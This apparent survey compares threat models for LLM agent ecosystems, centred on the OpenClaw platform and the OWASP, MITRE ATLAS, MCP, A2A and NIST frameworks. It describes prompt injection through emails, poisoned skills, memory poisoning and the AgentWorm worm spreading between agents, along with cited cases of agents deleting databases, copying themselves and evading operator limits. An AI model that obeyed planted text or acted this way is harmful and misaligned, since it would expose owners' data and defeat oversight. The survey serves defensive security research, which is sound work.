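# Shared Threat Models for LLM Agent Ecosystems: Plugins, Trust Boundaries and Spread Between Agents

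## Threat models and the parts of an agent ecosystem

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output turns into actions such as running a shell command, editing a file or sending a message. Many agents also load extensions that strangers publish, call outside services, take requests through chat platforms and pass work to other agents. The agents and everything they depend on form an agent ecosystem. Security researchers reason about attacks on an ecosystem by writing a threat model, which is a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and on what assumptions.

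Xu and Chen (2026) found in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* that studies often lack standardised threat models for plugins, trust boundaries, automated execution (an agent acting without a person approving the step) and the spread of a compromise from one agent to others.

### What a threat model contains

A browser extension that corrects spelling in web forms is a simple example, from outside AI, that shows the parts of a threat model. To do its job, the extension has to read whatever the user types on every site. One possible threat model for it is as follows.

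| Part | Question | Answer for the spelling extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | What needs protection? | The text the user types, including private messages |
| Attacker's position | Where does the attacker start? | The attacker runs a website that the user visits |
| Attacker's knowledge | What does the attacker know? | The extension's public code, but nothing about this user |
| Attacker's goal | What does the attacker want? | Text that the user typed on other sites |
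| Entry points | Where can the attacker's input reach the system? | The content of the web page, which the extension processes |
| Trust boundaries | Where do parts that deserve different degrees of trust meet? | Between page and extension, and between extension and its maker's server |
| Success criteria | What counts as a successful attack? | The attacker's site receives at least one sentence from another site |
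| Exclusions | What does the model leave out? | A dishonest extension maker, and a computer that already runs malware |

Changing one row of the table can reverse the verdict on the extension. Suppose the maker sells the extension, and the buyer ships an update that copies everything users type. The buyer doesn't have to cross the boundary between page and extension, because the browser installs the update as part of the extension. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through a component they install or update. A tester working from the table would be right to pass the extension, and a tester who assumed a dishonest maker would be right to fail it.

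Success criteria matter as much. Studies of agents usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack meets the study's own definition of success. Two testers will report different rates for the same software if one counts every attempt to send text out as a success and the other counts only text that arrives.

### One request through OpenClaw

Most of the 2026 studies of agent security use OpenClaw, an open-source platform that connects a language model to its owner's chat accounts, files and command line. It appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, changed names twice in January 2026, and gathered more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides it into seven components: the message channels, a central gateway, the system for plugins and skills, the agent runtime,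 the memory system, the outside provider of the language model, and an environment on the owner's machine that executes commands. An ordinary request can pass through all of them, such as a Telegram message asking the agent to find the caterer's invoice in the owner's mail, note the amount, and remind the owner on Friday to pay it.

The message arrives at an adapter, the code that links one chat platform to OpenClaw. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and hands it to the gateway, which authenticates connections and routes traffic between the other parts. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels answer a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Group chats are less protected. OpenClaw controls who may trigger the agent separately from whose text the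 model sees, and in its May 2026 guidance the default setting passed quoted replies and thread history to the model as received. **A stranger's text can therefore reach the model** inside a message from someone the owner trusts.

Next, the runtime assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step. Much of it comes from the workspace, a folder of plain text files on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the operating instructions, a persona file and a profile of the owner load in every session, and a long-term memory file loads in private sessions. The runtime adds the conversation so far and a list of available skills, then sends everything to the model provider.

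A skill is a folder that teaches the agent a task. It contains a file of natural-language instructions and often scripts. In the example, the owner has installed a mail-handling skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, where people publish skills for others to install. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the prompt holds only the name, description and location of each eligible skill, and the full instructions stay on disk until a task needs them. Because the publisher wrote the description, **a stranger's text is in the context window from the start of the session**, even if the agent never uses the skill.

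How far the platform trusts that publisher depends on whether the skill has loaded. OpenClaw's maintainers advise owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Once a skill has loaded, Suwansathit and colleagues observe, the runtime treats it as a trusted source of instructions with the operator's authority. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* states that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges. The trust boundary is therefore at installation, and each update crosses it again. A single command updates every installed skill, and by default the platform picks up a changed instruction file mid-session.

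In general, a plugin is any third-party extension of an agent, including skills. OpenClaw uses the word more narrowly, for a package of code that runs inside the gateway process and may include skills. Tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent functions such as calendar access, are also plugins in the general sense. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. A tool server's operator writes both the tool descriptions and the results the tools return, and the model reads both.

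After reading the mail skill, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, here a command-line mail program. The gateway forwards it to the owner's machine, where OpenClaw compares the command with a list of permitted ones and checks whether it needs approval. By default, these checks stop very little. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes running commands on the host without approval prompts as the intended behaviour for a single trusted operator. Sandboxing would confine the command to an isolated container. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the owner has to switch it on, but a diagram in OpenClaw's threat model labels the container as the default.

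The mail program returns the invoice, and its text goes into the context window, so anyone who knows the owner's email address can write into the model's input. Text from web pages, search results, attachments and pasted logs can enter the same way. The invoice might contain an instruction to send the contents of a folder to an outside address. If the model complies, this is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator.

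Computer security has long called a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that somebody tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites it. Likewise, the caterer cannot read the owner's files but the agent can, and the caterer uses the agent's access through the invoice. OpenClaw's maintainers write in its trust model that most of its failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

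The agent then notes the amount in its memory log for the day. OpenClaw's documentation recommends that an agent read today's and yesterday's logs when a session starts, so **if the agent copied an instruction from the invoice along with the amount, it would read that instruction again the next morning** in its own notes. The damage could also spread outside the workspace, which is only the default working folder. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that without a sandbox, the agent's tools can still reach other places on the machine.

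For the Friday reminder, the agent creates a scheduled job that remains after the conversation ends. OpenClaw also wakes agents periodically to look for work, about every 30 minutes according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the Bau Lab research group's account of running such agents. Either kind of run can start with nobody watching.

Finally, the owner may have more than one agent. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests one agent for private messages, with access to the calendar, and another for a team's support channel. By default the two can exchange messages, and either can read the other's conversations if it has tools and runs outside a sandbox. **Text from a stranger in the support channel can therefore reach the private agent** through a message from the support agent. Cross-agent propagation is when one agent's compromise leads to another's,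 whether through messages, delegated tasks, shared files or shared plugins. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents on different platforms exchange tasks. OpenClaw has a similarly named setting, but it governs messages within a single gateway.

Communication between agents is the only part of OpenClaw that Suwansathit and colleagues mark as exploitable at every stage of an attack, from first access to final damage. But only one of the 470 security advisories they collected concerned it, so that rating is based mainly on reasoning about the design.

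### Why the boundaries are hard to draw

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A programmer can send a database the query in one channel and a customer's name in another, and the database treats the name as data even if it contains query code. A language model has no separate channel for data. According to Xu and Chen, an agent framework joins trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single context window, and the model often cannot reliably tell them apart.

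Labeling outside content as untrusted helps to a degree. OpenClaw wraps this content in markers and strips out strings that imitate the special tokens some models use to mark the start of a system or assistant turn, because some self-hosted servers would convert the imitations into real special tokens. Stripping prevents that forgery, but the model may still follow a plainly worded request inside the markers, depending on its training.

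The origin of a text also gets lost as the agent works. Once the model has summarised the invoice, the summary is the agent's own output, and its wording doesn't show which parts came from the caterer. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend giving untrusted mail to a separate reader agent that has no tools or only read access, and passing its summary to the main agent. This limits what a reader agent compromised by prompt injection can do by itself. But a stranger may still have shaped the summary, and any two agents can use the channel that carries it unless the owner restricts it.

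OpenClaw places its trust boundary where ordinary software can enforce it. Each gateway has one boundary, around a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority, so people who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. Within the boundary, the maintainers assume that somebody can manipulate the model, and they try to limit the consequences.

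Under this clear rule, OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of prompt injection without further action unless the attacker also bypassed authentication, policy or the sandbox. They also do not count the default messaging between agents as a vulnerability by itself. These exclusions make sense for deciding which bugs in the code to fix, but a researcher who asks whether a stranger's email can empty the owner's mailbox will record a prompt injection that does so as a successful attack, even if the maintainers would close the report.

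### Risk lists, taxonomies and benchmarks

Writing on agent security often uses "threat model" for other things, such as a list of risks. An entry like "malicious skill" names what can go wrong, but not whether the attacker published the skill, took over an honest publisher's account or altered the file after installation. A defence against one of these attacks may be useless against the others, so a list of risks makes a good checklist but is not specific enough to determine what to test.

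A taxonomy sorts attacks or weaknesses into classes. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories, all filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by ten attack surfaces, the interfaces an attacker can reach. The gateway's network connection accounts for 121 advisories, the distribution of plugins and skills for 28 and the context window for 11. They then set the surfaces against six stages of an attack and call their taxonomy a "forward-looking threat model". The grid is a thorough inventory of entry points, but by itself it does not define the attacker, what the owner stands to lose or what counts as success. A filled cell means only that somebody could exploit that surface at that stage. The low count for the context window may also partly reflect what OpenClaw's maintainers accept as a vulnerability, since they reject reports that show prompt injection alone.

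A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, attacks and scoring rules on which researchers compare models or defences. Xu and Chen name AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, which test tool-using agents under hostile instructions, and PASB, which does the same in settings built around OpenClaw. Every benchmark implies a threat model, even if its designers never wrote one down, because where they plant the hostile text sets the attacker's position and the scoring rule defines what counts as success.

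Two results that OpenClaw's maintainers quote from other people's work show how much attack success rates depend on those choices. In a public contest with 272,000 attacks, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced, was 0.5%. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so an attack that made the agent openly send the owner's files to a stranger would have counted as a failure. In separate work, human attackers who adapted to the defence they faced succeeded more than 80% of the time against the best defences available.

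## Industry and government frameworks

Industry groups, protocol designers and the US government have published documents on agent security that people use as a starting point for threat models. Some list risks or attack techniques. Others give a procedure for analysing a system, or rules that software must follow when agents connect to tools and to each other. Researchers still have to add a lot to any of them, most often the attacker's position and the definition of a successful attack.

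### The OWASP list

The best-known risk list for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025), an organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, released it on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 specialists. Its site still offered that edition in late November 2026. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, gives an example of every entry. The table shortens his examples and adds whether each harm requires an attacker.

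| Entry | Example | Attacker needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An email hides an instruction, and an assistant that is summarising the thread sends the correspondence to an outsider | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | A crafted request makes an agent treat valid records as old, delete them and send data about them outside | Yes |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful GitHub credential leaks to a lesser agent, which deletes a private repository for an attacker | Yes |
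| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A GitHub tool returns output that steers the agent into operations the user never requested | Yes |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An agent reads a web page and runs the script that the page recommends | Yes |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Text that an attacker planted in an assistant's long-term memory distorts its answers weeks later | Yes |
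| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A fake agent with a copied description receives other agents' privileged instructions | Yes |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's false alarm leads other agents to shut down a network | No |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | An assistant with a poisoned memory reports that a payment passed its checks, and an employee approves it | Yes |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a company's production database | No |

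ASI04 is the entry for plugins. Sotiropoulos explains that agents load tools, prompt packs, MCP endpoints and other agents while they run, and trust these components without much verification. His GitHub example fits this description badly because nobody has to tamper with the tool. The attacker supplies metadata or parameters that cause the tool to return misleading output, which the agent then uses to decide what to do next. A victim who installed the genuine tool from an honest publisher could be just as exposed. The attack resembles the hostile invoice in the OpenClaw example, and an analyst could as easily file it under ASI01.

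Which defences work also depends on the attacker. Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests (inventories of a component, cryptographically signed by its publisher), pinned versions and sandboxes for third-party tools. Pinning protects an owner if an attacker later takes over the publisher's account, because the hostile update never installs. It does not protect against a publisher who was dishonest from the start, and such a publisher can also sign a manifest. ASI04 covers both attackers, so a product can address the entry and stop only one of them.

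ASI05 concerns code that an agent writes or fetches and then runs without strong validation. In the example, Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, obeyed a web page and ran commands that exploited a misconfiguration to get out of its container and onto the host machine. A person approving each command might have stopped it. But lack of supervision is a separate problem from unsafe code, since an unattended agent can delete the wrong calendar entries without running any unexpected code. OWASP's principle of "least agency" relates more closely to automated execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Sotiropoulos also recommends approval for individual actions. Neither recommendation specifies whether an owner who schedules a reminder has approved everything the agent does when the reminder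 runs.

Several entries each cover part of the problem of spread between agents. ASI07 deals mainly with messages that an attacker forges, alters or replays, and its remedies are message signing and mutual authentication. Those remedies would not stop a stranger's text from travelling from OpenClaw's support agent to the owner's private agent, because the support agent is the real sender of the message. OWASP's summary of ASI07 also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", meaning checks on the content of messages. Such checks would help here, but a tester would first need to know what a valid message looks like.

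ASI08 covers a single fault that spreads through linked agents and grows. The slides explain it in nearly the same way as memory poisoning, so readers must infer the mechanism from the example, in which defence agents accept a false alarm as authoritative and cut off parts of a network. The alarm may come from an attacker or from a model's mistake. ASI01 includes instructions hidden in another agent's output, and ASI10 includes agents that collude or copy themselves. A study of cross-agent propagation could therefore cite any of these three categories or memory poisoning.

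OWASP had less evidence for spread between agents than for most of the other risks on its list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, announced the list and called its risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". It names an incident for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI07 (insecure inter-agent communication) or ASI08 (cascading failures).

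### Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, sorts attacks by what the attacker does. Its ATT&CK database catalogues attacks on ordinary computer networks, and its counterpart, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as keeping access to a system, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim.

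The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies for what must be a later version, though the 170 probably includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. The phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, along with a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Studies that report their coverage of ATLAS therefore need to name the version they used.

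ATLAS is more precise than OWASP about plugins. Suppose an attacker writes a mail skill with hidden instructions and uploads it to ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. This is a separate technique, and MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists that registry as one place where it can happen. When an owner installs the skill, the attacker has used an agent tool to enter the owner's supply chain. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool*, such tools are attractive targets because a compromised tool can give the attacker access through the agent's other tools. MITRE D3FEND's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers the next step, when the victim invokes the tool while using the agent.

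Altering a harmless tool that the agent already has is a different technique. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* classifies this as a way to keep long-term influence, for instance by changing a tool's description over an MCP connection. ATLAS thus separates the dishonest publisher from the attacker who corrupts an honest publisher's work, and a tester can choose between them.

The entries do not specify what counts as a successful attack or what the attacker knows about the victim. Under MITRE's definition of publishing a poisoned tool, the injected prompt "can lead to a variety of impacts", so the attack could count as successful when the owner installs the tool, when the model follows the injected prompt or when data leaves the machine. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, gives defenders limited help. It links attacks to defences through the digital objects they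 touch, such as files or processes, but contributors had not yet defined any such objects for three of these four entries.

ATLAS clearly describes one way an attack can spread between agents, a technique called self-replicating prompts. The attacker's text makes a model copy that text into its output, where another model may read it. A skill can also infect several agents without replicating if they all install it, but an analyst would have to assemble that case from the supply-chain entries.

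### A method and two protocols

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a procedure for writing a threat model, in February 2025. The analyst divides a system into seven layers: the underlying models, data operations, agent software, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents and users meet. The analyst then lists the threats to each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, ranks all the threats and plans defences.

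MAESTRO's search across layers is useful for agents because specialists who each examine one layer could miss an attack that crosses several. A poisoned skill, for example, starts in a marketplace, enters the context window through the agent software and ends as a command on the owner's machine. However, MAESTRO groups components by function, and components in the same layer may warrant very different degrees of trust. OpenClaw's runtime handles both the owner's operating instructions and a stranger's skill. The analyst still has to draw the trust boundary between them and choose the attacker, so two teams can follow the procedure and produce conflicting threat models.

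Protocol specifications are the only documents in this group with rules precise enough to test software against. The November 2025 edition of the MCP specification requires a tool server that uses the protocol's authorisation scheme to check that an access token, the digital credential a client presents, was issued for that server. The server must not forward the client's token to another service. A tester can present a token issued for a different server and see whether the server refuses it.

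The MCP rules on content are much looser, and a mail server that passes every token check can still return a malicious invoice. Under the specification, applications should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it doesn't define how to decide which servers to trust. It requires the user's explicit consent before an application invokes any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. An agent that works overnight can't ask the user before every call, so the application's developers must decide whether consent at installation is enough.

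A2A makes similar assumptions about the connection between agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, its address and the kind of authentication it expects, and the agent that receives a request has to authenticate it. A2A allows publishers to sign their cards but does not require it. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI07, an impostor exploits this weakness by copying an agent's description, and other agents accept the impostor.

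A2A agents are designed not to show each other their memory, tools or internal reasoning. This lets companies connect agents without revealing how they work, but it also prevents the receiving agent from inspecting where a request originally came from. If a support agent has picked up a customer's hidden instruction, the agent that receives its next task can tell only that the task came from an authenticated agent. A2A lets a task pause until someone supplies more input. An application could use this pause to ask a person for approval, but the application decides when to ask.

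### NIST's three sources of risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for government and industry, began its work on agent security by asking developers, deployers and researchers what threats they see and what defences they use. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and only the new risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system.

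NIST divides these risks by source, and any of the three sources could lead an agent to delete all its owner's mail. The first is adversarial data that reaches the model during training or use, such as a hostile email containing instructions to delete the mail. The second is a backdoor deliberately planted in the model, so that a certain phrase triggers the deletion. The third is the behaviour of a model that nobody has compromised. If asked to tidy the inbox, such a model might delete everything in it. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies the wording of its task but defeats the purpose.

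The third source is hard to fit into a conventional threat model, in which the analyst first asks where the attacker starts and what the attacker wants. The tidy inbox case, for example, has no attacker. OWASP puts cases with and without an attacker in one list, where the invented maintenance task falls under ASI10 and the other nine entries mostly require an attacker. Under NIST's division, an author at least has to state which kind is in scope.

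Plugins don't fit neatly into the division. Hostile instructions in a skill are adversarial data, but a hostile script in the same folder is ordinary malware and works even if the model isn't manipulated. NIST set aside risks that agents share with other software, which probably excludes the script. It also excludes much of what researchers find on a real platform. Among the OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, far more involved the gateway's network connection than the context window.

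The request treats spread between agents and supply chains as open questions. It asks which threats are unique to systems of several agents, how methods for assessing agents compare with established supply-chain security, and how well people manage the risks when agents interact with other agents. NIST listed nine priority questions for respondents with little time. The list includes the question that touches on supply chains, but it omits both questions about several agents and the request's question about patching and updating agents.

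In February 2026 NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme to support industry standards and open protocols for agents and to advance research on their security and identity. It followed in October with tenets on agent identity, which is a real gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that speakers and attendees at a NIST workshop in May, which had more than 400 participants, discussed stronger control over the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. But proof of identity only establishes which agent sent a request, so OpenClaw's support agent could identify itself correctly and still pass on a stranger's words.

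NIST's work on terminology comes closer to providing the parts of a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft that was open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Filling in those categories would describe the attacker well. The draft covers machine learning in general, so the assets and trust boundaries of a particular agent system would still need to come from another source.

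### Incidents without an attacker

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. (NIST's documents have called AI "super intelligence" since September, following an executive order.) The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

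The practices depend on a new term, the control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. Of the three ways an agent might come to delete its owner's mail, only the third could therefore be a control incident, although the loss is the same in each case.

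Within this narrow scope, the practices cover more parts of a threat model than most of the other frameworks. The assets are the operator's controls and people's ability to oversee the agent. The agencies treat the agent as the attacker and assume that it will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They therefore recommend minimal access, single-use infrastructure, and a monitored gateway that allows connections only to listed addresses. The definition also includes a success criterion and an exclusion. Its weak point is the word "significant", because two organisations could disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

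Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection and backdoored models. He co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in wider guidance, but anyone who runs agents on untrusted mail will share his concern. In the agencies' defence, separate incident guidance already covers attacks on computer systems. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the US and its allies advised organisations to handle agent risks within established cybersecurity frameworks. NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse,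 malfunction and other unintended actions.

This division of labour is sensible in principle, and an AI laboratory testing its own model may find it easy to apply. It is harder to apply after something has gone wrong with a deployed agent. To decide which guidance covers the deleted mail, an investigator has to establish whether the context window contained a hostile instruction and whether the model acted on it. Participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that incidents are difficult to reproduce because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Ordinary network monitoring may also miss prompt injection. The investigator may need to contain the damage long before the cause is clear.

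Spread between agents makes the line even harder to draw. If an agent decides, without outside prompting, to get around its restrictions and persuades a second agent to help, the first agent's actions are uninstructed. It is unclear whether the second agent's actions are too, because the definition does not specify whether a misbehaving agent counts as an adversarial source. The practical problem of containment is the same either way. Workshop participants warned that isolating a single machine may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services. They wanted ways to revoke its credentials and limit what it is authorised to do.

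### How precise the frameworks are

The table below grades how precisely each framework covers each topic. A topic is "named" if the framework mentions it, "described" if the framework explains how it can go wrong or what people should do about it, and "testable" if the framework contains a rule that a tester could check without having to invent missing details. Each grade is based on the framework's most precise passage on the topic, so a "testable" topic may still be only partly covered.

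| Framework | Plugins | Trust boundaries | Automated execution | Spread between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Top 10 | Described | Described | Named | Described |
| MITRE ATLAS | Described | Left to the reader | Named | Described |
| MAESTRO | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| MCP specification | Testable for access tokens | Testable for access tokens | Described | Left to the reader |
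| A2A specification | Left to the reader | Testable for authentication | Named | Left to the reader |
| NIST request for information | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | Left to the reader | Described | Described | Named |

All the testable rules concern credentials, which ordinary software can check. Prompt injection begins after those checks, when a model reads text from an authorized sender. None of the frameworks has a testable rule for that stage, which is partly excusable because nobody has a reliable way to make a model keep instructions and data apart. But a precise test doesn't require a perfect defence. A framework could specify who writes the hostile text, where it enters, what the agent is allowed to do and which event counts as harm, and accept that products may fail the test.

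### Whether a common vocabulary helps

Supporters of the frameworks argue that people need shared names for attacks before they can compare defences. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks reports that, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Sotiropoulos and colleagues likewise present the OWASP list as a shared language. They report that Microsoft and NVIDIA cite OWASP's earlier documents on agents, that Amazon Web Services products refer to or incorporate OWASP's threat taxonomy, and that the internet company GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposal for naming agents into production.

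OpenClaw's maintainers organised their threat model around MITRE ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) reports that MITRE's researchers also mapped a set of OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS to identify "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. Defenders with limited time would want to know these first, and describing every incident in the same terms makes the techniques much easier to find.

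This is good evidence that the frameworks are useful for collecting and sorting incidents. The evidence that they improve security is weaker. OWASP's influence is self-reported, and its account mostly covers the taxonomy and guides that came before the Top 10. A company can also cite a taxonomy without protecting its agents any better. Even Thoughtworks lists ATLAS under "Assess", its label for things worth exploring, which falls short of recommending adoption.

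A common vocabulary also requires people to apply its terms in the same way. Sotiropoulos's GitHub example involves an external tool, a misleading instruction, a legitimate tool put to harmful use and an agent's borrowed authority, so four analysts could each justify a different OWASP entry. His slides, which are labelled a release candidate, use two names each for ASI01 and ASI06. Five months after OWASP published the list, participants in NIST's workshop were still discussing the need for consistent terms to classify incidents. A small study could measure the problem by giving the same twenty incident reports to several analysts and counting how often they pick the same entry.

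The older ATT&CK database provides a longer record of what a shared catalogue can do. Anthropic's researchers used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The common labels helped show that attackers' use of AI had shifted from breaking into systems towards work inside them. But the number of techniques an attacker used, traditionally a sign of how dangerous they were, had become nearly useless. The least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous, including the ability to chain many steps together. The study covers people who attack with AI, so it applies to attacks against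 agents only by analogy, but counting techniques one at a time presents the same difficulty when an agent chains tool calls.

In a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows, MITRE's own researchers showed that mapping rules to ATT&CK does not by itself reveal how deep or good the coverage is. Tests of agents could easily have the same problem. Two laboratories might both report that they tested a product against ATLAS's technique for poisoning an agent's tools, but if they defined success differently, their results would not be comparable despite the shared label.

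## Three threat models of one platform compared

OpenClaw's maintainers, a team centred on Peking University and a group at Texas A&M University have each published a threat model of OpenClaw. All three cover malicious skills and hostile text, but they assume different attackers and put the trust boundaries in different places. An attack that one group would record as a success may not count as a breach for another. (The Cloud Security Alliance has published a fourth model, which follows the layers of its MAESTRO method.)

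### Attackers, exclusions and success

OpenClaw's maintainers keep two editions of their threat model, both still at version 1.0-draft. *Threat Model*, the edition on the project's trust website, listed 37 threats in May 2026 under eight tactics from MITRE ATLAS. The documentation edition has the same tactics and five trust boundaries, but it listed only 22 threats in late November. According to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenClaw Trust*, a listing of the website's source files, the website edition has its own data file, so a change to one edition may not appear in the other.

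Part of the gap comes from counting threats differently. The website lists a malicious skill separately as a way in, a way to run code, a way to persist and a way to steal credentials, and those entries make up four of its six critical threats. The documentation has one entry for installing a malicious skill and another for stealing credentials. More substantially, the website has an entry for memory poisoning, but OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, the matching page in the documentation, covers only malicious skills, poisoned updates and altered configuration. That page rates the risk that remains from a poisoned update after existing defences as high, while the documentation's summary table rates the overall risk as medium.

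Each edition covers more than one kind of attacker. One threat involves someone who intercepts a pairing code, another someone who has stolen an access token, and another a dishonest publisher. Maintainers have to plan for all of them, but a tester who works from the list still has to choose where the attacker starts and what the attacker knows.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make those choices explicitly in *AgentWorm*. They built a worm, an attack that copies itself from victim to victim, for OpenClaw agents that share a chat channel. Their attacker is an outsider who can post in the channel like any other member, publish skills on ClawHub, control what certain web addresses serve, and read public information about OpenClaw. The attacker cannot reach an agent's files directly, change OpenClaw's code or intercept private messages. The threat model also excludes conventional software exploits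 and physical access, and it assumes the default settings of OpenClaw release 2026.3.12.

Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if the worm's text is in its main instruction file, the text takes effect when a new session starts, and the agent then passes the worm on without further help from the attacker. This definition excludes some worrying outcomes. When they blocked shell commands, the attack's overall success rate fell to zero, even though the worm still wrote itself into the instruction file in about three quarters of trials and most agents still passed it on.

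Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M started from the defects in the 470 advisories instead of from an attacker. The six stages in their grid are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from MITRE's ATT&CK database. They added context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that the model itself generates a request for the harmful action. OpenClaw's command checks then treat that request as ordinary. The attacker in this threat model could be anyone who can reach one of the ten interfaces.

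### Where the boundaries fall

The table arranges the boundaries by what they separate. The last column shows how many advisories Suwansathit and colleagues assigned to each of their ten attack surfaces.

| What meets | OpenClaw | Zhang and colleagues | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside callers and the gateway | Channel access | None | Gateway connection (121), channel input (119) |
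| One conversation and another | Session isolation | None | Channel input, in part |
| Outside text and the model | External content | Context | Agent context window (11) |
| A skill's publisher and the owner | Supply chain | Supply chain | Plugin and skill distribution (28) |
| A skill and the agent's instruction files | None | Skill | None |
| Instruction files and the next session | None | Configuration | Agent context window |
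| The model and its tools | Tool execution | Tool | Tool dispatch (69), command policy (77) |
| Tools and the host machine | Tool execution | Supply chain, for skill packages | Container (39), host operating system (3) |
| The model provider and OpenClaw | None | None | Model provider (2) |
| One agent and another | None | Context | Inter-agent communication (1) |

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of "boundary". The maintainers use it for places where OpenClaw performs a check, such as a list of permitted senders. Zhang and colleagues use it mostly for places where a check is missing. Suwansathit and colleagues list interfaces, whether or not anything guards them.

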